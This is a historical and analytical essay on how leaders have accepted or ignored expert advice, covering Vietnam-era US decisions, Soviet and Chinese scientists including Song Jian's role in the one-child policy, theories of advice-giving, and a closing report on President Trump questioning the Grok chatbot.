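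Johnson had also inherited the commitment. Richard Betts, in The Wilson Quarterly (1983), traces it through Eisenhower to Truman, who began paying for the French war. Each president who added money or men made it harder for the next to say that South Vietnam did not matter. Republicans had spent years blaming Truman for the loss of China, and Johnson expected worse if he lost South Vietnam. Francis Bator, his deputy national security adviser, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* that Johnson knew Vietnam was quicksand but feared that abandoning it would wreck his domestic programme in Congress. The fear was reasonable, though less so after his landslide in November 1964.

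Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate, which let everyone feel that they had heard the other side. William Bundy even remembered Johnson commissioning the October memorandum, although the State Department's historians could find no record of such a meeting. Johnson gave Ball a hearing several times, but none of the officials who controlled the troops, aircraft or budget supported his position.

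McNamara did control them, and by 1967 he agreed with much of it. In January he told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies. Because this testimony dates from the time, it is a more reliable guide to his views than his later memoir, which Ford calls "above all, selective". He had partly succeeded in November 1966, when Johnson held the bombing at its existing level. Then the commanders pressed for more targets, and by the end of April Johnson had approved the mining of rivers and attacks on a steelworks, power stations and airfields. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* dates the decline of his influence to the 37-day pause, which he had urged on Johnson and which brought no talks. His mistake about the pause made his views on the bombing less credible.

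In May 1967 McNamara proposed confining the bombing of North Vietnam to the area south of the 20th parallel. In a second memorandum, on 1 November, he recommended stopping it altogether. Johnson never answered that memorandum, and before the end of the month the public learned that McNamara was leaving to run the World Bank. Two months later the communists attacked cities all over South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. On 31 March 1968, a month after McNamara left the Pentagon, Johnson announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of the North. His commanders set the limit at the 20th parallel, as McNamara had proposed in May 1967.

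## Soviet and Chinese leaders and their scientists, 1961 to 1987

An American official who lost an argument about Vietnam could testify to the Senate, write a memoir or, like Ellsberg, give documents to a newspaper. Soviet and Chinese experts had almost no public to appeal to, and their leaders could end their careers. Those leaders followed some advice and refused some, but an expert who thought they had made a mistake had fewer ways to get them to reconsider.

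### Sakharov's two warnings

Sakharov doubted that anything could have talked Stalin out of building a hydrogen bomb, but in the 1960s he twice tried to talk Stalin's successors out of an escalation. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests that autumn, ending a pause it had kept with the United States and Britain since 1958. In a note he passed to Khrushchev, Sakharov wrote that new tests would mainly help the Americans and endanger the test-ban talks.

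Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and answered it over dinner, in front of everyone. Sakharov writes in his *Memoirs* that Khrushchev called him a good scientist but said he should leave foreign policy to the specialists, and that Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. Khrushchev had a point, since the decision was partly about putting pressure on Kennedy over Berlin, which Sakharov knew little about. But Sakharov was well qualified to judge which side would learn more from new tests, and Khrushchev did not answer that part of the note.

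The tests began on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, about 50 megatons, with a bomb Sakharov had helped design. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and in 1962 it held nearly a hundred tests, more than in any other year. Sakharov was right about the American response but too pessimistic about the talks, which produced a treaty in August 1963 that banned all tests except those underground.

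His second warning concerned missile defence. In July 1967, a month after Kosygin rejected Johnson and McNamara's proposal to limit it, Sakharov wrote secretly to urge the party leadership to accept the proposal. He argued that a defence could not stop a massive attack, that it would encourage both sides to build more missiles, and that the Americans were better placed to win such a race. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, but the leadership refused.

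The treaty of 1972 did roughly what Sakharov had proposed, but there is no good evidence that his letter contributed to it. By then the United States had started building a missile defence, which gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to negotiate. He was no longer advising them. In 1968 he had let an essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulate in typescript, and after foreign newspapers printed it, the government removed him from secret work.

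### The generals and Afghanistan

The Soviet generals who opposed invading Afghanistan got much the same answer Khrushchev had given Sakharov. Afghan communists had seized power in 1978 and were losing control of the country. In March 1979 they asked for Soviet troops, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, refused. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, argued that Soviet soldiers would end up fighting the Afghan people. By December a rival had overthrown and killed the Afghan leader. Andropov suspected the new leader of turning to the Americans, and he and Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov now wanted to send troops.

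On 10 December Ustinov told Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, to prepare about 75,000 men. Ogarkov objected that this was too few to stabilise the country, that Afghans had never tolerated foreign soldiers, and that an invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Ustinov told him to carry out his orders and not to lecture the Politburo, and Andropov told him to leave policy to the party. The troops went in two weeks later and stayed for nine years. About 14,500 of them died, and the government they left behind fell in 1992.

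Most of this story comes from officers who told it after the war had failed, when they had reason to emphasize their objections. But the Politburo's minutes from March contain a similar case against intervening, so the leaders already knew the risks. They changed their minds because they had become more afraid of losing Afghanistan, much as Johnson feared losing South Vietnam. Sakharov condemned the invasion to foreign journalists, and in January 1980 the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

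### Velikhov and "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led a group of scientists who studied how to respond. They advised against building a Soviet copy. The Soviet Union could instead add warheads and decoys, build missiles whose engines burned out sooner, or attack the satellites, for a small fraction of what the American system would cost. Kent had reasoned similarly when he found that the Army's missile defence did not allow for what the Soviets could do next.

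The Soviet defence industry wanted its own programme, and in 1985 the leadership approved a large set of research projects on missile defence and space weapons. In May 1987 a new rocket launched a mock-up of a laser station, which failed to reach orbit. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made Velikhov's "asymmetric response" his public policy and never paid for a full copy of Reagan's programme. In February 1987 he also stopped demanding limits on it as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles. Sakharov, whom he had just released from exile, and some of his own advisers had urged him to do so. The two countries signed the treaty that December.

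Velikhov had advantages that Sakharov and Ogarkov lacked. Gorbachev knew and trusted him, and the course he recommended cost less. His advice was also easier to check. Soviet scientists had no open debate of their own about missile defence, but American physicists who opposed Reagan's programme were publishing similar calculations that they could use.

### A missile scientist's model of population

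Song Jian was a Chinese expert on missile guidance, but his most famous advice was about how many children people should have. He had trained in the Soviet Union and was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010).

Song came across the mathematics of population by chance. In 1975 he visited a Dutch university, where Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician, ran out of conversation and took him for a beer. According to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Olsder described a study of how to correct the age structure of the population on an imaginary island that nobody entered or left. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* quotes the resulting paper, in which a population must be "steered" to a chosen age profile as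 fast as possible through the birth rate.

This is a problem in control theory, the mathematics of guiding a system to a target. A missile engineer knows where the missile is and how it moves, and adjusts the fins so that it arrives. In Song's version the population, counted by age, took the place of the missile, and the average number of children per woman took the place of the fins. The calculation repeats three steps for every year:

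1. Everyone who survives becomes a year older.
2. A share of each age group dies, according to a table of death rates.
3. Women of each age have children, who form the new youngest group.

The third step calculates the number of births. The number of women at each age is multiplied by the share of childbearing that happens at that age, and the results are added up and multiplied by the average number of children per woman. Suppose there are 10 million women at each age from 20 to 29, and a tenth of childbearing happens at each of those ages. The sum is then 10 million, so an average of three children per woman gives 30 million births a year, and an average of one gives 10 million.

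Song's group projected China's population a century ahead and found that, at three children per woman, it would reach 4.26 billion by 2080, according to the Taipei Times (2026). This can be roughly checked by hand. *Stability Theory of Population Systems and the Critical Fertility Rate of Women*, a Chinese paper on the subject, estimated that the country's population would hold steady at 2.17 children per woman. At three children, each generation would be 3 ÷ 2.17, or about 1.4, times the size of the one before. A century contains three or four generations, so a billion people would become roughly 3 billion. The real figure would be higher, because so many Chinese in 1980 were young and had not yet had children.

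The group also calculated an ideal population for 2080 from assumptions about China's future resources and economy. The result was 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of the population at the time. To reach it, China would cut fertility to one child per couple by 1985, hold it there for 20 to 40 years, and then raise it slowly to the replacement level. In engineering, the fastest way to reach a target is usually to push the control to its limit and hold it there until the system is nearly on course. Much of the severity of Song's plan therefore came from choosing such a low target and trying to reach it quickly.

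### Why the demographers could not answer

Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented six projections at a national symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. Guo, Yi and Zhang write in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (2026) that the projections "decisively crushed" the cautious, qualitative arguments of the social scientists. Mao's government had destroyed demography as a discipline but protected defence science, so Song, unlike his rivals, had computers and enormous prestige.

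One of those rivals was Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer who had never been to college. He told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a hundred years of population within an hour, at a time when hardly anyone had a computer. Liang watched the director of the government's family planning office become absorbed in the demonstration and concluded that the leaders would accept Song's methods.

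Liang had good arguments. He warned that a one-child rule would leave China with too many old people, too few workers and soldiers, and families in which one child had to support two parents and four grandparents. He also thought farmers would never accept it. The arithmetic that produced Song's 4 billion also supports the warning about ageing, since at one child per woman each generation would be less than half the size of the one before. But Liang could not produce projections of his own, and the officials in the room could not have judged between his and Song's anyway.

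Chinese officials could have asked about the inputs to Song's model. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied Song's work closely, told Marketplace (2010) that the model had a weak empirical basis because China had no reliable population data. The headline projection also assumed three children per woman when fertility was already lower. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, under a harsh campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. An official could have found this mistake without understanding control theory.

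China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011) makes a similar error. It credits Song with discovering in 1977 that the population had grown by an average of 2.5 per cent a year for ten years, and would reach 4 billion by 2050 unless growth slowed. But growth had already slowed to 1.57 per cent by 1975, a decline that the ten-year average conceals.

### What went wrong

Song's model treated fertility as something the government could set. This was nearly true in the cities, where fertility was already about 1.5 births per woman in 1978 and work units could watch their employees closely. But farmers needed children to work the land, and only a son could be expected to support them in old age, because daughters joined their husbands' families. White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, describes villagers who hid pregnancies, bribed officials and sometimes killed the people who had forced abortions on their wives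 or daughters. Some families killed newborn girls.

The government responded with more force. In 1983 alone, according to Whyte and colleagues, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. National fertility still fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because the government neglected the campaign for late marriage while it concentrated on the one-child limit, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. In 1984 the government began allowing many rural couples whose first child was a girl to have another.

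The model also needed the ratio of men to women as an input, but the policy changed that ratio. Parents who could have only one child, or one more, often aborted girls. In the early 2000s, China recorded about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, when the normal ratio is about 105. Some researchers find that the imbalance began to grow in the 1970s, which would mean the one-child rule made an existing problem worse.

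The economic case for the one-child rule was weak even judged by the government's own goal. Deng Xiaoping's government wanted output of $1,000 per person by 2000, and scientists told it in 1979 that this required keeping the population below 1.2 billion. If the population had reached 1.3 billion and the extra 100 million people had produced nothing, output per person would have been about 8 per cent lower, which the Chinese economy of the 1980s and 1990s could make up in about a year. The population in 2000 was about 1.27 billion, over the limit despite the policy, and the country still exceeded its economic goals.

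Song's plan also required fertility to rise again once the population was on course, which may have been its worst assumption. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and now pays parents of young children. But births fell to 7.92 million in 2025, compared with 14.33 million in official projections made at the time of the repeal (Yi, 2026, *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*). Guo and colleagues think that people who grew up in one-child families want small families themselves, though they also blame the cost of raising children. The share of the population aged 65 and over rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 15.9 per cent in 2025.

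Officials long defended the one-child policy by saying it had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace the number to a study that extended the slow decline in birth rates between 1950 and 1970 in a straight line to 1998. The study counted the shortfall below that line as prevented births, and arrived at 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the figure and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the policy with the large fall in birth rates during the 1970s. In 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme, the rate fell by almost 40 per cent by 1998.

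The demographer Daniel Goodkind argued in a 2017 paper that the 400 million figure might have merit after all. Science (2017) reported that some colleagues wanted the paper withdrawn. There is some evidence that coercion reduced births, at least later on. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that denying promotion to officials who missed their birth targets explains close to half of the fertility decline of the 1990s. But fertility was already dropping below the replacement level by then, so this success worsened the later shortage of young people.

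China could have had most of the benefit with much less suffering. In 1985 Greenhalgh and another researcher calculated that Liang's alternative, two children with late marriage and a long gap between births, could keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. Liang had persuaded the government in 1984 to let him try it in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. He reports that by the 2000 census the county's birth rate was below the national average.

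Bad projections also helped keep the one-child policy going. Surveys in the 1990s showed fertility far below replacement, but most Chinese experts assumed that families were hiding births, and the government used an estimate of 1.8 children per woman. The demographer Guo Zhigang argued in 2004 that the true figure had dropped below 1.5, and later work supports him. When officials considered a general two-child policy, one research team predicted that births would peak at almost 50 million a year. The government therefore began in 2013 with a version that covered about an eighth as many couples. When it later allowed all couples a second child, births peaked at about 18 million a year.

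### Did Song persuade the leaders?

Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, gives Song the decisive role, arguing that he redefined China's population problem, created the radical solution of one child for almost everyone, and convinced the leaders that it was "the only way out". White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, agrees that scientists with faulty data persuaded Deng that the policy was necessary.

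Whyte and colleagues think the leaders had mostly made up their minds already. After Mao's death they were desperate to raise output per person and wanted stricter birth limits, and Song's projections gave them a scientific-sounding reason. Liang, who lost to Song at Chengdu, also thinks Greenhalgh gives Song too much weight. Olsder in effect agrees, since he believes the policy would have come even if he had never told Song about his paper.

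The dates mostly favour the sceptics.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1978 | Party leaders begin to consider a one-child limit |
| 1979 | Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposes the policy; sterilisations of women more than double in a year, to 5.3 million |
| December 1979 | Song and Li present their projections at Chengdu |
| 11 February 1980 | An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, calls one child per couple the "only and best way" |
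| 7 March 1980 | The same newspaper publishes an article on population targets by Song and three colleagues |
| 25 September 1980 | The party's Open Letter asks its members to have one child |

The idea of a one-child limit clearly did not come from Song, and the party was promoting it before most of its members could have read his argument. The Library of Congress (2013) dates his article almost a month after the editorial. But senior officials saw his work before the public did, and the party still had to decide whether to impose the limit on nearly everyone at once. Some leaders, including the future premier Zhao Ziyang, doubted that this was feasible. Song helped to win over many of the doubters at a secret meeting in April 1980, and according to the Taipei Times, the leaders decided to carry out Chen's proposal only after hearing the figure of 4.26 billion.

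So the government probably used Song's model to justify the one-child limit, but followed his advice in making it so strict and nearly universal. The strict version lasted only about four years in most of the countryside, but the sterilisation campaign of 1983 took place during those years.

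## Why leaders accept or refuse advice: explanations since the 1970s

Chinese officials accepted Song's projections without being able to check them, and Johnson's advisers dismissed war games whose predictions turned out to be right. Scholars began looking for general explanations of such decisions while Americans were still fighting in Vietnam. They first looked at how presidents organise their advisers.

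### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist who had worked at RAND, studied American decisions to commit forces, intervene or escalate. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he argued that a president should use his officials' disagreements instead of suppressing them. He made the case for multiple advocacy, a procedure in which advisers with different views argue before the leader on equal terms. Eisenhower's Solarium exercise came close to this.

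In George's system, the president acts as a magistrate, hearing the advocates and then deciding. A custodian, normally the national security adviser, makes sure every serious option has an advocate and gives extra help to the weaker side. The custodian also watches for nine malfunctions that George had found in past decisions, such as when only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions. George insisted that the custodian should not also advise the president, defend policy in public, guard the president's political power or carry out decisions, because any of these jobs would conflict with running a fair debate.

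Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, list what the method needs. The advisers must hold different views and have roughly equal influence, competence, information, staff and bargaining skill. The president must take part, and there must be enough time to argue.

The Vietnam debates of 1964 and 1965 failed most of these tests. Ball argued almost alone against men who ran whole departments, and McGeorge Bundy, who held the custodian's job, favoured the bombing and dismissed the war games. The Chengdu symposium of 1979 failed differently, because although Liang got to speak, Song had the computers and the prestige.

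Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb is harder for George to explain. Able people had argued both sides in writing for three months, and Acheson had listened to them at length before he recommended going ahead. A longer final meeting might have led Truman to ask whether the atomic stockpile was enough, but he might well have made the same decision.

Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is a better example of the method's value. George cites an account by I. M. Destler, who also published a critical reply to him (1972). Only the Army really wanted the weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of proposing a change, so the question did not reach the president until a formal review of the options put it before him.

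In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, published thirty years after George's article, George and Stern (2002) concluded that such practices had helped governments find avoidable errors. They added that presidents had used them so unevenly that their effect was hard to measure.

Appointing a devil's advocate is an easier substitute. After the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles, Robert Kennedy recommended always having one. But as Renshon and Renshon point out, someone playing the part usually doesn't look for allies or try to block the decision, as a real dissenter would. The Pentagon had a tougher version called the "murder board", a group of experienced officers who tried to find enough flaws in a plan to kill it. The planners of the disastrous 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran did without a murder board to protect secrecy, and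 reviewed the plan themselves.

### Betts on the limits of procedure

Richard Betts doubted that better procedures could prevent such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that governments caught by surprise had usually received a correct warning. The evidence was ambiguous, as it nearly always is, and leaders dismissed the warning. He therefore blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology and much less on analysts' oversights.

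In one of his examples, the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than it would in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged. When he was right in October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria achieved surprise. Something similar happened to McNamara after the bombing pause he had recommended produced no talks.

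Betts thought that the usual reforms either took more time than leaders had or replaced one kind of error with another, and the earlier cases show how this happens.

| Reform | New error it can bring | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for the worst the enemy could do | The government spends heavily against a threat that does not exist | The Gaither panel wanted 600 ICBMs; in 1961 the Soviets had about four |
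| Give every view an equal hearing | Bad arguments gain as much as good ones | At SAC's request, officials could have heard the case for preventive war every year |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Officials feel they have heard the other side and stop listening | Ball in 1965 |

In 1976 the CIA ran an experiment similar to the hypothetical annual hearings on preventive war. It let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet aims and forces, and the panel overstated several Soviet weapons programmes.

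Betts also questioned George's demand for equality among advisers. A president can give the weaker side more staff, but he can rarely equalise influence or skill. Even if he could, he would still have to judge between experts who disagreed about things he did not understand, as Churchill had to with Lindemann and Tizard. Betts did not change his mind, and the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, describes him as especially critical of people who think better analytic procedures can prevent failures.

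Teaching leaders about their own mental habits may not help much either. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which people read about the common mistake of explaining others' behaviour by their character and ignoring their circumstances, then made it themselves. In another experiment, people made this mistake less often if they were told beforehand that they would have to justify their judgements, but telling them afterwards had no significant effect.

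Betts's account fits the Soviet decision on Afghanistan well, since nine months earlier the Politburo had discussed the arguments against invading. It fits Johnson less well, because he seems to have known he was gambling. Studying failures also leaves out the warnings leaders were right to dismiss. Eisenhower trusted his own judgement over the Gaither panel's missile figures, and if the Soviets had built the missiles, he would be a standard example of a leader who ignored his experts.

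### An adviser with different aims

A leader may also have good reason to discount what an expert tells him. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an adviser who knows the truth but wants something slightly different from what the leader wants can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the right number of missiles to build is somewhere between 0 and 1,000, with every number equally likely, and only a general knows it. The leader wants to build exactly that number, while the general always wants 100 more. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the number they want, so missing by 200 is four times as bad as missing by 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general's bias is 0.1.

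The general cannot usefully give an exact figure. If the leader took his word for it, he would say 500 when the right number was 400. The leader would expect this and subtract 100, so the general would say 600, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But he can still credibly say "few" or "many":

1. The two sides understand "few" to mean fewer than 300 and "many" to mean more.
2. Knowing nothing else, the leader builds the middle of the range, which is 150 after "few" and 650 after "many".
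3. If the right number is exactly 300, the general wants 400, which is equally far from 150 and 650. He has no reason to prefer either word.
4. If the right number is lower, he does better by saying "few", and if it is higher, by saying "many". So he tells the truth.

A dividing line at 500 between "few" and "many" would not work. The leader would build 250 on hearing "few" and 750 on hearing "many". A general who knew the right number was 450 would want 550, which is closer to 750 than to 250, so he would say "many" even though the accurate answer was "few".

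With a bias of *b*, two messages divide the range at 0.5 − 2*b*. With any number of messages, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before, and *j* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1 ÷ [2*j*(*j* − 1)], as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives. Three messages therefore need a bias below one-twelfth, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives an equivalent rule. The table applies this rule to several levels of bias, and its last column compares the leader's average squared error with his error without an adviser.

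| Adviser's bias | Most messages he can credibly use | Where they divide the range | Error that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any number | He can report the exact truth | 0% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere | 100% |

The general in this example already knows the right answer, so making him more brilliant would not help the leader; only bringing their aims closer together would. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even a perfectly informed adviser is of no use. A much less knowledgeable adviser who shared the leader's aims could be more useful. If he could tell only whether the right number was above or below 500, he would leave 25 per cent of the error, compared with 37 per cent for the all-knowing general with a bias of 0.1. The general too would be better off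 on average if he could bind himself to tell the truth.

The general also gives more information when he asks for little. "Few" narrows the answer to a range of 300, but "many" only to a range of 700. For the same reason, McNamara's 1967 testimony that bombing could not stop the flow of supplies deserved more weight than the same claim from an opponent of the war, because McNamara had run the bombing.

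The model fits the Air Force's request for as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara knew that the Air Force wanted a large force, so he could learn little from the figure about how many missiles the country needed. In the model, an adviser's bias limits what a leader can learn only when the leader cannot check the adviser's claims, and Air Force officers could check most of what Wohlstetter's team told them about bomber bases. The model fits Gouré's reports from Saigon less well. It assumes that a leader knows his adviser's bias and corrects for it, so nobody can fool him. But Washington officials seem to have believed Gouré because they liked what he told them.

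### Loyal advisers and able ones

Leaders also choose their advisers, and some deliberately choose less able ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation in "Dictators and their Viziers" (2011). In their model, an able vizier (a sultan's chief minister) is dangerous because he can tell when a plot against the ruler is likely to succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that half of all plots succeed, and that a minister gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 20 by joining a failed one, and gains 2 by staying loyal. A minister who cannot tell good plots from bad ones would lose 5 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. An able minister recognises the plots that will succeed and betrays the ruler only in those cases, when betrayal is most dangerous to the ruler. A ruler whose enemies are weak can risk appointing able ministers, but an insecure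 one is safer with mediocre ones.

Sonin explained the idea in a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. He called it a "toy model" that is useful for showing roughly how things work but poor at precise forecasts. His example was Hitler, who replaced professional commanders with old party comrades in the last months of the war. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add that repression makes the problem worse. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty, and nobody competent is in a position to stop a disastrous decision.

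The danger was real for Khrushchev. In October 1964 his colleagues removed him, and Leonid Brezhnev, whose career he had advanced, replaced him as party leader. The model may also help explain why Soviet and Chinese rulers tolerated brilliant weapons scientists. Sakharov's ability to judge whether a bomb would work did not help him judge whether a coup would succeed. Mao had little use, by contrast, for demographers, who studied how the government's policies were affecting the population.

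But the model explains a ruler's appointments better than it explains why he ignores the able people he keeps. Ogarkov was a capable chief of staff, yet the Politburo overruled him on Afghanistan and then left him in his post for almost five more years. American advisers could not overthrow a president, but they could embarrass him in public, so presidents had a milder version of the same worry.

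### Did the strategists matter?

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubted that advice often affected what leaders did, although explanations of why leaders follow advice assume that it did. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he argued that strategists from Kennan to Henry Kissinger mostly gave politicians respectable reasons for policies they had chosen on other grounds.

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, gives the strategists more influence. His history *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981) treats their ideas as an important part of how governments came to understand nuclear weapons, but also shows how often politics and the armed services shaped the result. Kaplan gives them still more influence in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), which credits a small group, many of them at RAND, with shaping American thinking about nuclear war.

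Kuklick's view explains Gouré's success in Washington, Forrestal's use of the Long Telegram and much of Song's influence. The best evidence against it is the bomber-base study, which helped persuade the Air Force to change its plans. The hotline is weaker evidence, because others besides Schelling proposed it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as influence. Kuklick looks for decisions that would have gone differently without the strategists, and finds few. Freedman also counts the concepts officials used in their arguments, such as deterrence and second-strike capability. This influence is real but hard to disprove because it is hard to date.

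The justification for a policy can itself influence later debate. McNamara used assured destruction largely as an argument against buying more missiles. Once he had announced it, anyone who wanted more missiles had to explain why the existing ones could not meet that standard.

### How good were the forecasts?

Whether leaders should have listened more depends on how often the experts were right. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian (not the Air Force's Glenn Kent), directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning* (2018) describes how Kent tried to turn prediction into something like a science.

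Kent first looked at how estimates were worded. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Nitze, who then headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, asked what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

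The difference could decide a question like whether to start a preventive war. In one of the earlier invented cases, attacking is worthwhile only if the later war is more than 30 per cent likely. A president who read "serious possibility" as 20 per cent would wait, and one who read it as 80 per cent would attack.

Kent proposed assigning numbers to the words, so that "probable", for example, would mean about 75 per cent. A colleague complained that odds would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's shop. Kent answered, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." The intelligence agencies still resisted numbers for decades.

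Clearer wording could not make the estimates correct. In September 1962 Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the first were already there or on their way. Kent later explained that his analysts had not believed Khrushchev would make such a mistake. According to a later study that Renshon and Renshon cite, the analysts knew about many of the mental traps that analysts now learn to avoid, but fell into them anyway. McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected missiles because he could not see why else the Soviets would install so many air defences. Having been right when his own experts were wrong may help explain why he so readily sent back their pessimistic draft on Vietnam a few months later.

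The office also failed to foresee the Berlin Wall and Khrushchev's fall, though it did anticipate Sputnik. Nobody could work out an overall score for its accuracy. Abbott Smith, who succeeded Kent, compared the estimates to the Bible, in which a reader can find support for almost anything. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, found them so opaque that he had his own staff write competing ones, and in 1973 the CIA's director closed the office. Without a score, a leader could not measure his advisers' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the predicted events occurred.

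Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about twenty years. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better on average than if they had given every outcome equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several ideas and often doubted themselves. A leader who wants a clear answer is nonetheless likely to prefer the expert with one big idea.

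Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Starting in 2011, he led a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Training and teamwork improved people's accuracy, and the best forecasters used the most finely graded probabilities, as Kent would have hoped. Scoblic notes that these forecasters reportedly beat CIA analysts by a wide margin.

Even a good forecasting record can mislead when the event that matters is rare. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said, "I was only wrong twice." A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts, because an enemy who sees that he has lost surprise may call it off, and the analyst then looks foolish.

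Matthew Connelly and nine student co-authors argued in the *American Historical Review* in 2012 that many wrong predictions had been useful. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarises their case. American officials repeatedly tried to predict when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to attack. After Chinese forces entered the Korean War in late 1950, Vandenberg said it was only eight months away. No attack came, but imagining one in repeated studies taught officials how bad it would be. After a war game about Berlin in the Kennedy years, one player wrote that it was "very hard to get a war started".

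The argument is plausible for the war games, where the players' reluctance is on record. It is weaker as an explanation of forty years of peace, because Soviet archives opened after the Cold War revealed no plan for a surprise attack on the United States. The predictions also did harm, as Connelly and his co-authors acknowledge. They helped justify an enormous arsenal on hair-trigger alert, and the armed services learned to produce forecasts that suited their budgets. After Strategic Air Command won control of the nuclear war plan in 1960, its computer simulations showed new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

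## Leaders and AI advisers, 2023 to 2026

In December 2025 Elon Musk visited the Oval Office, and President Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and his legacy. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) reported the meeting in Time the following October, relying on an official who was there. Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to answer users' questions. Even the engineers who build such models can only partly trace how the models arrive at an answer, so the advice is opaque, as Lindemann's bombing figures were to Churchill's ministers.

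### What Trump asked Grok

While Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a passage quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). An official said Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Other officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

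This does not show that the answer caused the raid. Trump was already using force against Venezuelan boats, and his question suggests he was already thinking about capturing Maduro. Grok reportedly predicted a reaction and recommended nothing. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, found no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. Nobody has published the conversation, and the account of Grok's answer depends on one unnamed person. It is too early to class the episode as advice adopted or advice used as justification, because the public does not know when Trump decided or whether the answer mattered to him.

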